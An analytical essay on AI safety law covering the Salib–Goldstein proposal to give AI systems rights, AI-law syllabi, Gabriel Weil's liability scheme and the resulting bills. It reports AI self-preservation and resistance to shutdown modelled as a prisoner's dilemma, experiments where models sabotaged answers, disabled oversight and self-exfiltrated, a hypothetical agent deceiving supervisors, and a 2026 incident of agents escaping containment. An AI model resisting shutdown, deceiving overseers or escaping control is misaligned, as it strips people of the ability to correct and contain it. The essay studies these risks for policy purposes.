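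Salib came to the subject through free speech. His *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, published in the Washington University Law Review in 2024, argues that the constitutional guarantee of free speech does not cover what an AI system produces. He discussed the paper on the Houston Law Review's *The First Amendment Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The argument bears on catastrophic risk because a state might forbid companies to release a model that gives instructions for making a virus. If those instructions counted as protected speech, a company could ask a court to strike the law down.

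Salib also took positions outside his university, at the Center for AI Safety, LawAI and the research group Forethought. According to Forethought's *Peter Salib*, his current project treats law as "an alignment technology". Corporations and states are powerful and pursue their own goals, but legal systems give them reasons to behave reasonably well, and Salib wants to extend this method to AI.

Two other contributors to the 2024 Lawfare agenda also published in a good journal, the Washington University Law Review, independently of the symposium. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* argued for regulating before rare but catastrophic failures occur. Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* proposed that AI engineers should need licenses and be liable for malpractice, as doctors are. Salib's next article went to the Virginia Law Review, one of the most prestigious in the country.

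Arbel and Salib now direct the Center for Law and AI Risk, an academic center on the subject the consortium set out to promote. They also write for a wider audience. AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* lists a joint article in which they oppose nationalizing AI and favor narrower government powers, including a right to pause AI.

Interest in AI safety law has spread beyond the field's founders. In February 2026 the Law and Technology Workshop's *Private Law & Emerging Technology Workshop* (2026) scheduled a paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on the limits of liability and insurance in regulating AI safety. A young field needs papers on the limits of its proposals, and this one went before specialists in private law, who can judge the legal half of its argument.

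### Why humans and AI systems might fight

The Lawfare agenda's comparison with human agents fails because a court can take nothing away from an AI system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes giving AI systems something that a court could take away. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong and a research affiliate of the Center for AI Safety.

They are concerned with AI systems that pursue goals at least partly in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with wide margins in both directions. Weaker systems don't matter for the argument because people can switch them off. Much stronger ones could overpower humanity at little risk to themselves, so no law would restrain them.

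Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals match the company's by 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one that matches by 80%. Being deleted or retrained would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, which gives the system a reason to treat people in general as opponents. A half-hearted attack would only provoke a stronger response, so each side does best to strike decisively.

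Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. "Attack" covers anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order follows from the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that fighting destroys value, and that attacking is better than being attacked. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

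Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties, a lawyer's likely first response to an AI attack, would not deter a system that already expects to be deleted. They also reject a right not to be deleted, the sort of protection that people worried about AI suffering tend to propose, even though it keeps the peace in their model. Under their version of this rule, companies still exploit the AIs but treat them less harshly. The payoffs are 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for AIs, and the AIs prefer obeying to fighting.

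This result depends on the numbers chosen. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount would satisfy both sides. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, and the AIs must receive more than 1,000, or they would rather fight. The right is also a gift, and the more generous it is, the more humans give up, so AIs would have good reason to expect humans to take it back.

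### How contracts could change the game

Contracts work differently because both parties gain. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview by Daniel Filan (2025), Salib described ordinary commerce between humans and AIs. People might sell an AI system computing time for its own purposes, and in return it might work on a treatment for a cancer. If either side defaulted, a court could order it to perform. Salib ruled out the simplest version, an agreement not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, no judges would be left to enforce it.

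Each bargain creates a little value, and a war would end all future bargains. Suppose, using the numbers above, that trade adds 100 a year to each side's 3,000. After 20 years of peace, each side has 5,000, as much as it would get from a surprise attack, and after that peace is worth more. A patient player would therefore rather keep trading.

Contracts alone wouldn't be enough, because an AI system that couldn't keep its earnings would have no reason to enter into contracts. The proposal therefore includes the right to own property and to sue over basic wrongs such as theft or damage. Salib gave Filan the example of a future OpenAI model with money in a digital wallet. If Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, emptied the wallet today, the law would treat the coins as his to take. Filan suggested that reputation might protect such dealings without new rights, as it does in many everyday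 arrangements. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, especially in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, but he thought that large economies full of strangers also need courts.

Many people have worried that AI systems would resist shutdown, but it took some knowledge of private law to notice that the law already gives contract and property rights to corporations, which are not human and do not always behave well. Property rights also make punishment possible, because a court can fine an AI system that has money and wants to spend it. The article presents these rights as the foundation for imposing duties on AI systems later.

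Salib and Goldstein slightly overstate what their game theory shows. They write that contract rights could make cooperation "the dominant strategy", the best choice whatever the other side does. In the simple example with 100 a year, it isn't, because a player who expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding off. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, which is a real improvement on the original game, but mutual attack remains stable too. Each side would still need reason to trust the other, and people and AI systems would have to build that trust when they knew least about each other.

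### What the proposal needs from AI systems

The most serious objection is that trade requires humans to have something to sell, and an AI system that outperformed people at every task might not need them. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economists' idea of comparative advantage. If a system could earn $10,000 an hour designing drugs or save $100 an hour inspecting a roof, it would do better to design drugs and pay a person to inspect the roof, even if it were the better inspector. On this view, people could stay useful long after AI systems had overtaken them.

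The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, and a person who inspects roofs might not earn enough to eat. The principle also depends on AI time being scarce. Salib and Goldstein mention elsewhere in the article that an AI system can copy itself instantly. Each copy needs chips and electricity, so its time would still have a price, but that price could fall a long way. At some point the land and power that people use might be worth more to the systems than anything people could sell them. Salib told Filan that a sufficiently strong AI system falls outside the prisoner's dilemma, and that the value of having humans around then becomes a separate question.

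Another worry is that AI systems would use their new wealth to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, and argue that wherever the rights have any effect, the expected effect is good. Even if the rest of their argument is right, timing is still a concern. By their reasoning, AI systems that expected humans to withdraw the rights would go back to preparing for conflict, so a government that had granted the rights too early could not safely correct the mistake.

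All of this assumes that an AI system has lasting goals and pursues them rationally. The article supports this partly with experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, facing replacement by systems with different goals, slipped errors into their answers and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other computers. But at least some of that behavior served goals that the researchers had written into the models' instructions. In another cited experiment, Anthropic produced a misaligned Claude to see whether it would hide its goals during safety tests. These results show that models can scheme when given a goal, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training gives a model stable goals of its own. Without such goals, it's unclear what purpose a long-term contract would serve.

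The model also treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by saying that identical copies of a system may act as one, and that the first human-level system might crowd out investment in others. But several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another, so many players seem at least as likely. A bargain with one system wouldn't bind its rivals, and Filan's list of topics includes proxy wars between AI systems.

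Engineers could test these assumptions much better than lawyers could. The paper was presented in draft at the Center for AI Safety, law schools and two Oxford institutes, so it had some exposure to technical readers before the student editors handled it. Publication in this format is also slow. Salib was discussing the paper with Filan in June 2025, and the final version came out a year later. It classes today's AI systems among those that humans can reliably control. The Hugging Face incident came the following month. OpenAI did regain control, so the classification may still be right, but "reliably" now seems too strong.

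### What law students are taught

Frazier's main contribution to the field was Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, which any professor could copy and change. He thanked the Legal Priorities Project for encouraging it. The 16-week course starts with the catastrophic harm that unregulated AI might do, then covers specific threats and the legal tools for reducing them. Frazier also planned a mailing list for professors to exchange readings, but it had not started when he wrote.

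He calls it "not a technical course". Students need no prior knowledge of AI and learn some fundamentals in class. A project in which each student identifies a risk and proposes a remedy counts for 60% of the grade. The project includes a memo to an official who could act on the proposal and a ten-minute pitch, which classmates score. Short papers on particular threats count for another 25%. The papers identify who could reduce each threat and what legal authority they have.

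That is good practice for a legislative aide. But accuracy about the risk itself counts for only part of a 10% component, and Frazier acknowledges that the professors are still learning about AI too. A student could misunderstand how a model works, propose a well-drafted statute based on that misunderstanding and still do very well.

Other courses start with the technology. The *Syllabus for My Spring 2024 AI Law Class* (2024) follows its introduction with a class on machine learning and another on foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. The professor who posted it asked readers what to cut, which suggests that the subject has more material than one course can easily cover. Columbia Law School's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs technical tutorials with legal doctrine, so that students see, for instance, how a system's workings affect who owes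 a duty of care.

The University of Virginia goes furthest. Nachbar, a law professor, and Evans, a computer science professor, teach a joint class at the law school. The computer science students must program well enough to complete a tutorial in PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models. They need no legal background, but they work closely with the law students all semester, and the professors grade the two groups separately. Working together avoids the problem with Frazier's template, because the computer science students can correct law students' mistaken ideas about models. However, many law schools would struggle to arrange a class that needs two professors from two departments.

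Stanford's approach is somewhere in between. Its law students can take a university course on AI governance in which a law professor, Nathaniel Persily, grades them, and they must write at least 25 pages on any topic within the subject. At Salib's own school, *Artificial Intelligence* (Levine and Todd, 2026), the course for fall 2026, instead covers intellectual property, privacy and regulation. Graduates who advise companies will probably use that material sooner than anything about prisoner's dilemmas. Levine and Todd both practice at the law firm Polsinelli, and they grade by examination.

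In September 2025, Arbel and Salib also introduced law students to the subject in an hour-long lunchtime talk at Harvard. The talk, Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), assumed no technical background and set aside time for questions about careers.

### The objection from present harms

Critics of work on catastrophic risk often complain that it draws attention from people whom AI is already harming. For example, a lender's software may reject applicants because it learned from biased past decisions. Those applicants need lawyers now, and a professor who spends the year on the rights of future AI systems isn't helping them. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has a course on rival worldviews in the governance of frontier AI, and the replication of biases is among the concerns it covers. Students compare each camp's assumptions and hear from guests, including Gabriel Weil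 on liability for catastrophes and Tyler Whitmer on lawsuits for safer AI.

Catastrophic risk doesn't seem to have crowded out many other subjects, at least in the classroom. In *Artificial Intelligence Law*, Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst (2024) shared a reading list for their general casebook and expected the list to help dozens of professors who were about to teach the subject. Houston's course is about privacy and intellectual property. Journals also publish on other subjects. The Texas International Law Journal's February symposium, *Critical Perspectives on AI* (2026), covered national security, private governance, labor and the environment.

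The complaint is stronger when applied to money. Donors fund fellowships on catastrophic risk, such as LawAI's. A law student who cares about both subjects may reasonably choose the one that offers a stipend, and a young professor may choose the one that offers workshops and travel funds. Frazier's template lets students write about a short-term risk, so a student could spend the semester on the lender's software and earn the same grade as a classmate who wrote about engineered viruses, but she would still have begun the course with catastrophic risks.

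## Gabriel Weil's liability proposal and the state bills that followed

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property that a court could take away. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argued in 2025 that the House moratorium broke the Byrd Rule, focuses instead on the companies that build the systems, which already have substantial assets. He wants courts to make these companies pay for the catastrophes they risk as well as the harm they cause. State legislators have since put a small part of his plan into bills.

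Weil came to AI from climate policy. He studied physics and political science before law school and later worked for the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to *Gabriel Weil*, a profile by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group whose board he joined in 2025. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil said he had known about AI risk for more than a decade through the effective altruism and rationalist communities but had thought of it as a technical problem. In the summer of 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings social scientists and philosophers into AI safety research, where he was the only lawyer in a group of 15 to 20. His mentor, Alan Chan of the Mila research institute in Montreal, helped him with the technical side.

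Much of Weil's earlier work dealt with externalities, or harms that fall on strangers. A tax suits carbon dioxide because emissions can be measured, while a particular flood can't be traced to a particular power station. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats AI as the reverse case, because nobody can measure a model's danger the way they can measure emissions, but a victim can often trace an injury to one company's system. Weil also teaches tort law, so he was already familiar with the approach he proposed.

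### Why ordinary liability falls short

The hospital whose computers an intruder shut down with a company's model would lose a negligence case if the company had run every test that careful developers run. The hospital could argue that nobody should have released such a model at all, but courts don't treat staying out of a business as a reasonable precaution. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compares this to a case against an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done.

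In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability under an old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as dynamite blasting or keeping a pet tiger. The activity must be uncommon and carry a large risk to others even when everyone involved is careful. He would apply the rule to a model if its developer knew or should have known that it posed a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. Dylan Matthews notes in Vox that the rule would not cover a chess program but would cover a system that could synthesize biological weapons. A judge would decide whether the rule applies, and if it does, the jury would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like.

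Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of companies that can't pay. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a large enough disaster might leave no working courts. Even for smaller disasters, Weil told Filan, liability insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. A company that could kill a million people therefore risks losing little more money than one that could kill several thousand.

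Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses this problem by proposing punitive damages that "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe, so that the company pays when it causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. He knew of no earlier proposal to use tort law this way.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

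Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer with billions at stake is likely to be more cautious than a founder who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If a company could find neither an affordable policy nor investors willing to put up the money instead, it could not deploy the model.

Courts could adopt strict liability on their own, and Weil was mildly optimistic that they would. He thought the change to punitive damages was probably too big for them, and only a legislature can require insurance. Courts also can't announce a rule before a case arrives, and the scheme works only if companies already expect to pay damages when they decide whether to deploy. Most of the proposal therefore depends on legislators. Weil told Filan that when legislators reform tort law, they almost always make it harder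 to sue.

### What the scheme would charge

If deploying a model carries a 1% chance of an accident that the company could pay for and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected catastrophic loss is 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. These figures are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any version of the scheme. Nobody will collect anything if the catastrophe happens, so courts have to recover the $1 billion through accident cases. Only one deployment in 100 leads to an accident, so they have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for each one.

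That is ten times what Weil thinks an insurer would cover. The table holds the catastrophe constant and varies how often a warning accident happens. The last column is for a company that can pay at most $20 billion, and it leaves out ordinary compensation.

| Chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed per accident | What the company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
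| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $20 million |

Under Weil's scheme, a company expects to pay the full amount it should only when warning accidents are common. In the 1% case, it expects to pay a fifth of that amount, because most of the award is uncollectible. Weil designed the scheme because defendants can't pay for a catastrophe, but with these numbers the company can't pay the full award for a near-miss either.

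Insurance would help if anyone sold it. An insurer that accepted these figures would charge a little over $1 billion for a $100 billion policy, which is the price Weil wants the company to face before it deploys. Some states, including New York and California, don't let companies insure themselves against punitive damages, so legislators there would also have to change that rule. If insurance were compulsory but unavailable, companies could deploy only the systems that investors were willing to back with $100 billion. Weil accepts that outcome, but someone who considers the 0.01% figure unrealistic won't.

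#### A factor of 100

In his clinical trial example, Weil sets punitive damages at $2 billion, the whole expected catastrophic loss, but does not divide that by the chance that the trial would go wrong. If that chance was 10%, the company could expect to pay only $200 million for a risk with an expected loss of $2 billion.

His general formula handles this correctly, at least as he first defines it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, written for an effective altruism forum, he gives a plaintiff's punitive damages as

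S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate, $1 billion in the invented case. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected. If the accident does $50 million of damage to one plaintiff, C_T is 1% of that, or $500,000. C_P/C_T is then 100, and multiplying it by N gives an award of $100 billion.

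A few paragraphs later, though, he says that estimating C_T means working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would be $50 million, so the fraction would be 1 and the award only $1 billion. The company would then expect to pay one hundredth of the cost of the risk it took. The first definition fits his stated aim, which is for companies to expect to pay roughly what they expect to cost everyone else. If a legislature copied the formula without choosing between the definitions, the two sides in each trial would be left to argue over which one applies, and in this example the choice changes the award by a factor of 100.

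The E terms measure how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophe. Weil sets the figure at 1 if precautions that halve a type of accident would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and at 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. An agent that deceives its supervisors should therefore lead to much heavier punitive damages than one that makes mistakes with invoices. Without this term, a company could save money by preventing small accidents while ignoring the larger danger.

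#### What a court would have to estimate

A jury would have to estimate, as of the day of deployment, how likely the catastrophe was, how large it would have been, how likely the accident was, and how far the two share a cause. The accident complicates this because it shows that the system was more dangerous than its makers thought, but also makes a catastrophe less likely, since the company will presumably withdraw the system.

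Small disagreements about the probability of catastrophe could change an award enormously. If the company's expert put it at 0.001% and the plaintiff's expert put it at 0.1%, the award in the hypothetical case would be either $10 billion or $1 trillion. Weil thinks juries can be wrong as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to the average award. That is right if companies can pay every award, but a company with $20 billion pays the same whether the jury awards $100 billion or $1 trillion, and pays less whenever an underestimate brings the award below $20 billion. Even with unbiased juries, its average payment would be too low to deter it sufficiently.

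Existing law adds more obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. The ratio is 200 in Weil's clinical trial and 2,000 in the invented accident. He acknowledges both obstacles and says some precedents allow high multiples. Also, in almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone dies, but nobody can recover the value that life had to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that courts would apply it that way, but he wants legislators to fix it.

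### The bills

Weil's best-documented influence is in Rhode Island, where he says he helped design Senate Bill 358. The sponsors, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson, quoted his support in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI".

The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), applies to models above a compute and cost threshold, and to victims who weren't using the model. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fake emails and covers its tracks. Today the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill they would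 have to show that the agent's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have anticipated it. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, so a court would presume that the agent had the state of mind of a person acting the same way.

The developer has a defense if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, so "strict liability" is a slightly misleading label. The rule resembles the one for employers, who pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work however carefully they hired and supervised. Strict liability for dynamite, by contrast, applies even when no one did anything wrong.

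The bill also omits compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near-misses, the two parts of Weil's plan that deal with catastrophe. Because it excludes harm the user intended, it would not make a developer liable if its model helped a terrorist make a virus. The bill would help the victims of the fake emails, but it does fairly little about catastrophic risk.

Neither version got past its first committee. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* records that on 11 February 2025 a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and its *SB 358* records that a Senate committee did the same on 18 March.

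#### The 2026 rewrite

Carson tried again the following year with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new text drops the compute threshold and also covers injuries to users. But it makes the human standard of care an "absolute defense" that defeats claims under the common law and existing statutes as well as claims under the bill.

If a diagnostic system misses a tumor that a competent doctor would also have missed, and the developer knew about the flaw and kept quiet, the patient could try to sue today over the concealment. Under the 2026 text, the developer could apparently escape that claim too by showing that the system did as well as a doctor, which would leave some victims worse off than they would be without the bill.

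The drafting is also careless. The defenses apply to a "covered model", but the drafters removed that term from the definitions along with the threshold, so a court would have to guess whether the defenses protect every developer. On 26 March 2026 the committee again recommended further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052*, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* lists no Senate companion. Weil influenced this version at least indirectly, since much of the wording comes from 2025, but his published account of his role covers only the 2025 Senate bill.

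#### New York and the Future of Life Institute

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, introduced a similar bill, the Understanding Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act, in June 2025. The main clause of New York Legislature's *A. 8833* matches that year's Rhode Island bill almost word for word, including the exception for defamation. According to the summary in BillTrack50's *NY A08833*, the New York bill also has the presumption about mental states and the human standard-of-care defense. The two drafts clearly share a source, which is strong evidence that the New York bill drew on the text Weil helped to write, but it doesn't show that he took part there. The bill went back to an Assembly committee in January 2026, the last step BillTrack50 records.

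In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for any state to adopt. The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that only use or resell a model are exempt, and a developer can't shift its liability to them by contract. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, stays liable for five years for catastrophes it could reasonably have foreseen.

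The model bill uses the same legal rule as Weil but doesn't name him. The rule is much older than his paper, so the similarity doesn't show that he influenced the bill. It matters more that the institute's bill, unlike his proposal, imposes liability only after a catastrophe and doesn't require insurance. The bill would work well for a disaster that does $3 billion of damage, which a rich company or a large insurance policy could cover. For a $10 trillion disaster, it would produce a judgment that nobody could collect, which is the problem Weil wrote his paper to solve.

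The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, making contracts or appearing as a party in court, so a state that enacted it would rule out everything Salib and Goldstein propose.

#### The opposite approach in Illinois

In February 2026 Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would reduce AI developers' liability for disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the "critical harms" it covers include death or serious injury to 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that had published a safety protocol and transparency report would be liable for such harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a developer could also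 qualify for this protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements.

The Illinois bill's thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's bill, but its effect is the opposite. A merely careless developer that caused 150 deaths would pay under the institute's bill and under ordinary negligence law, but not under this one. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a change from mostly opposing restrictive bills. The bill gives developers valuable protection from lawsuits over mass deaths in exchange for the small burden of publishing a protocol, though one can defend it as a way to get safety plans from companies that might otherwise reveal little. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee under a rule for measures that miss a deadline.

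| Proposal | When the developer pays | Connection to Weil | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island 2025 | The system does what would be a wrong if a human did it, and the user is innocent | He says he helped to design it | Held for further study, February and March 2025 |
| Rhode Island 2026 | Much the same, with stronger defenses | Reuses much of the 2025 text | Held for further study, March 2026 |
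| New York A 8833 | As in Rhode Island in 2025 | Near-identical main clause | In committee, January 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Any catastrophic harm, regardless of care | Same legal rule, no documented link | Published July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm caused intentionally or recklessly, if the developer published its safety plans | Opposite approach | Returned to Assignments, May 2026 |

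### Frazier and other critics

Kevin Frazier, who wrote the template syllabus on AI safety law, came to oppose early state liability. By June 2025 he was a fellow at the University of Texas law school and supported the federal moratorium. According to Weil, Frazier argued that social norms around AI were still forming, that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small developers most.

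Weil replied that disagreement about the danger is a reason to use liability. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, and they will get it wrong in one direction or the other, whereas a court waits until somebody has been hurt. If the optimists are right, few people will be hurt and companies will pay very little.

This is a good argument for making companies compensate their victims. It is weaker for the punitive part of Weil's plan, because a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and the experts who disagree in Congress would also disagree on the witness stand. Weil answers that every policy for reducing the risk relies on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. He seems right that a guess made after a failure is better than one made before it, though the jury would still be guessing.

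Strict liability can vary from state to state, although Weil argues that it doesn't because it gives companies nothing to comply with. Two consecutive Rhode Island bills differed on which victims could sue and which defenses would defeat their claims, and juries in different states could award different damages for the same catastrophe. Weil accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability law. He objected to the moratorium because it would have removed state rules without replacing them.

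Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wants more regulation, also objects. Weil wrote his 2024 article in response to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who had described tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrived. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that relying on liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover the risks, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that they do.

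Weil's formula could discourage developers from testing their models. Damages depend on what the developer knew or should have known, and a company that runs fewer tests leaves fewer alarming documents for a plaintiff to find. The "should have known" standard is meant to cover such a company, but the plaintiff would have to prove that it ought to have run a test, and strict liability was supposed to avoid that kind of inquiry into reasonable care.

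#### Causation, bankruptcy and silence

Even under strict liability, a victim has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the company's conduct. Weil gave Filan the example of a driver who cuts someone off and delays her by 30 seconds. If another car hits her two miles later, the first driver isn't liable, though the crash wouldn't have happened without him. The harm from a misaligned AI system is easy to foresee in general terms, since company executives talk about it in public, but hardly anyone could foresee the particular way it happens. Weil admits that there is no single precedent to overturn, and that plaintiffs would depend on judges willing to look at the harm in general terms.

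Liability cannot cover some harms, however judges rule. If Chinese companies learned from a model that Meta had released openly, and the competition led OpenAI to rush out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta responsible for the resulting harm. Weil suggests regulating open releases directly for cases like this.

Lawfare has published a proposal for "shared residual liability" among frontier AI firms, for cases where the defendant can't pay. Going by the name, other developers would cover the rest. That would increase the money available and give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But it would also make careful companies pay for reckless ones, and even the industry's combined assets would not cover $10 trillion.

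The objection Weil takes most seriously is that the worst disasters might come without any warning accidents. He concedes that his proposal works poorly if developers and their insurers expect few warning accidents. In the forum discussion under his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also agreed that companies might work hard to eliminate these accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

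The table above shows how much they could save. If the company with $20 billion cut the chance of a warning accident from 1% to 0.1% and did nothing about the catastrophe, its expected punitive damages would fall from $200 million to $20 million. In theory the formula prevents this by raising the award to $1 trillion, but the company couldn't pay that. The E terms don't help, because they only adjust the size of an award that already can't be collected. An AI system that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them would also cause no warning accidents, without any effort from the company. Weil said in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect this, and most of his plan depends on the assumption that it won't happen.

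### The Hugging Face breach

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the first real test of the argument for liability. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that hundreds of agents escaped. LawAI noted that by the time of its August event, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain their agents.

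This supports Weil's argument. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because care doesn't remove the danger, and four well-funded organizations that took safety seriously enough to run tests had each lost control of one. But the whole industry may instead have built its test environments badly. If a properly isolated network would have contained the agents, then OpenAI was negligent and no special liability rule is needed.

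The other requirements are harder to meet. The rule is about physical harm, and the agents damaged computer systems. It also covers only uncommon activities, so the answer would depend on whether a judge described the activity as training frontier models, which few companies do, or using AI agents, which millions of people now do. The breach is better evidence for Weil's view of the danger than for his legal claim.

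The Rhode Island bill would also have been a poor fit for the breach. Hugging Face would have had a case for strict liability because it wasn't using the model and breaking into its systems would be a crime if a person did it. But the drafters had imagined an innocent customer using the model, and in this incident, the most prominent so far, the user was OpenAI itself. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and might well have anticipated that its agents would try to hack something. If so, the strict liability clause would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence.

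The damage was also far too small to fall under the Future of Life Institute's bill. Only Weil's punitive damages are designed for an accident like this one, in which the agents did modest harm but could have done much more.

### The Senate after the breach

Congress was already considering liability before the breach. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability, the law covering harm from defective goods. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

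After the breach, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Weil had warned Filan about this kind of trade in 2024. He didn't object to federal safety rules, but he wanted any such statute to include a savings clause saying that it doesn't displace tort claims, because a court might otherwise read the statute as preempting them.

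On 30 September, Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He argued that AI agents are products and that makers of faulty products must pay for the harm those products cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the senators that agents now work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that companies had made to the White House, saying they could simply decide to stop being morally bound.

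Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which extends the federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

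In his speeches Hawley says that "if you break it, you pay for it", which is strict liability. His bill doesn't go that far. A developer that took reasonable precautions and still lost control of its agents would owe nothing, so the hard questions about what counts as reasonable care would return. But the bill also carries prison sentences, as Murphy pointed out, and executives can't escape those through bankruptcy or insure against them. For the defendants in the table who can't pay, prison may be a better deterrent than any award of damages.

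The bill covers only hacking, and as of early October 2026 it had just been introduced. Its prospects are poor for now because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### The numbers nobody can supply yet

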